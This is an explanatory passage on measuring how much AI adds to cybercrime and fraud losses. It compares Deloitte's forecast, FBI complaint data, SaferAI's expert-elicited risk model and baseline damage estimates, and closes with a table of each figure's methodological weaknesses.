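This forecast has matched total reported losses very well so far, but it was 24 times too high for fraud that uses AI in 2025. Although the complaints miss some uses of AI, AI would have to be behind nearly every reported loss to close that gap.

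The forecast's success is also weak evidence about AI's effect, because losses were already growing this fast. The losses victims reported rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2023, or 37 percent a year, and for most of that time few criminals had access to generative AI. Extending that trend without considering AI gives $43 billion for 2027.

Deloitte would have needed a fourth scenario, in which criminals don't use AI, to isolate AI's contribution to losses. The $18 billion difference between the conservative and headline figures is closer to an estimate of that contribution than the full $40 billion is, although the conservative scenario also includes some AI use. The forecast for business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, has the same problem. Deloitte gives losses of $2.7 billion for all such fraud in 2022 and $11.5 billion for "generative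 AI email fraud" in 2027 under the aggressive scenario. The two figures cover the same category only if all business email fraud in 2027 involves AI.

### A model with a baseline

A team led by the non-profit SaferAI took more care over the comparison. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from simple phishing to espionage by governments. For each one they estimated

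**expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

They did this first for attackers who get no real help from AI, using records mostly from the previous two or three years, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability. The difference between the results is the harm that AI adds. For example, 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, cause an expected loss of $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30 percent, the loss becomes $143 million, of which AI has added $93 million.

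An attacker has to complete every step of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and a 55 percent chance at each, an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 percent, the attack succeeds 7.8 percent of the time, an increase of more than half.

No records show how much AI changes these factors, so Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered ransomware attacks in which criminals lock up the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand payment. Murray and colleagues set five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task that an AI system could solve in one of two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each factor at each level, the specialists gave a best guess,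 the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again.

A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produces a whole distribution of possible losses instead of one number. For amounts such as damage, the average of the fitted range is

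**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

If the damage from an attack is most likely $500,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $5 million, the average is $1.2 million. Raising only the highest value to $20 million triples the average to $3.7 million, so the average depends heavily on the value experts know least about.

AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the loss in the other two, government espionage and ransomware at large companies, but the method probably explains part of that result. Finding enough human experts for all nine scenarios was impractical, so Murray and colleagues used them for one and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts in the other eight. The simulated experts sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the example above,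 suppose AI raises the most likely damage from $500,000 to $600,000, but the new range runs only from $300,000 to $1 million. The average then falls from $1.2 million to $0.6 million, although the typical attack has become worse.

On the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates. One human expert gave a number that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

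These comparisons, and one specialist's review of the simulated estimates, are the only validation. They test whether estimators agree, and nobody has yet checked the results against actual losses. The model assumes that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. It also treats its factors as independent, but in practice a very profitable kind of attack would attract more criminals and prompt companies to spend more on protection. Some of these effects could be larger than anything in the formula, which is a reason to also ask experts directly about the total loss. Narrow questions are still useful because they let a reader see exactly where two experts disagree.

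Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they don't add the nine scenarios into a total because each covers only a small part of cybercrime. They report increases mostly as ratios, so anyone who wants dollar figures needs a reliable estimate of losses without AI. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study those losses in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. They estimate yearly damage from cybercrime and then ask how much AI would have to increase it to add $1 billion or $10 billion.

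How much AI must increase cybercrime damage to add $10 billion depends on the baseline, which varies enormously between sources, as GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out. If the baseline is the $442 billion that scammers stole worldwide in 2024–25, according to research that UNICRI cites, the increase must be 2.3 percent. If it is the $6 trillion that Cybersecurity Ventures forecast for 2021, an increase of 0.17 percent is enough, which is too small for any existing measurement of cybercrime to detect.

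### When one unlikely disaster outweighs everything else

An expected total also includes losses from disasters that have never happened, each multiplied by its probability. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyber attack on a grid. Assuming a day without power costs each person $150, the loss would be $105 billion.

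| Assumed chance per year | Expected yearly loss | Chance of no such attack in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | 98% |
| 1% | $1.05 billion | 82% |
| 5% | $5.25 billion | 36% |

At 1 percent, this one scenario adds more to a yearly total than all the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025. The expected loss in the last row is 50 times that in the first, but past data can't show which row is right, because 20 years without an attack would be unsurprising at 0.1 or 1 percent and quite possible at 5 percent. Leaving such events out isn't safe either, because losses from cyber attacks have a heavy tail.

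A total for AI should include only the risk that AI adds. If AI raises the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.5 to 1 percent, its share is half of the $1.05 billion average yearly loss. An analyst can also report the disaster separately, as a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $105 billion, since no actual year will resemble the average. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer this form, and recognise that asking experts for averages is a poor way to capture extreme losses.

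Insurers depend on such estimates but are at an early stage in accounting for AI. In a 2026 briefing, CyberCube called on cyber catastrophe modelers to start including AI, because many companies could come to depend on the same few AI and cloud providers and fail together. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, from the cyber insurer Resilience, calls AI's effect on cyber risk "clear and evident" but has a section headed "AI attacks: where are they?"

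The table below applies the same tests to each AI figure as to the older software totals.

| Figure | Sample | Scaling | Overlap | Baseline | Attribution to AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY: $4.3 billion | 975 executives at large companies | None beyond the respondents | Unclear, since one loss can involve several risks | None, and gains from AI not subtracted | Executives' judgement | None |
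| Hallucinations: $67.4 billion in 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| BetterUp: $9 million a year per 10,000 employees | 1,150 American desk workers | 40% of employees affected | Little, since it counts only recipients' time | None in the headline figure; 20 extra minutes per instance in the survey | Recipients' judgement | None |
| Deloitte: $40 billion in 2027 | FBI complaints and specialists' scores | Growth of 32% a year | Fraud with and without AI combined | No scenario without AI | Not separated from ordinary growth | $22 billion in the conservative scenario |
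| FBI: $893 million in 2025 | 22,364 complaints | None | Little | None | Any reference to AI | None |
| Murray and colleagues: increase in expected loss for nine kinds of attack | Nine experts for one kind, simulated experts for eight | Four factors multiplied | Avoided, since they don't add the nine together | Attacks without useful AI | Difference between results with and without AI | Full distribution |
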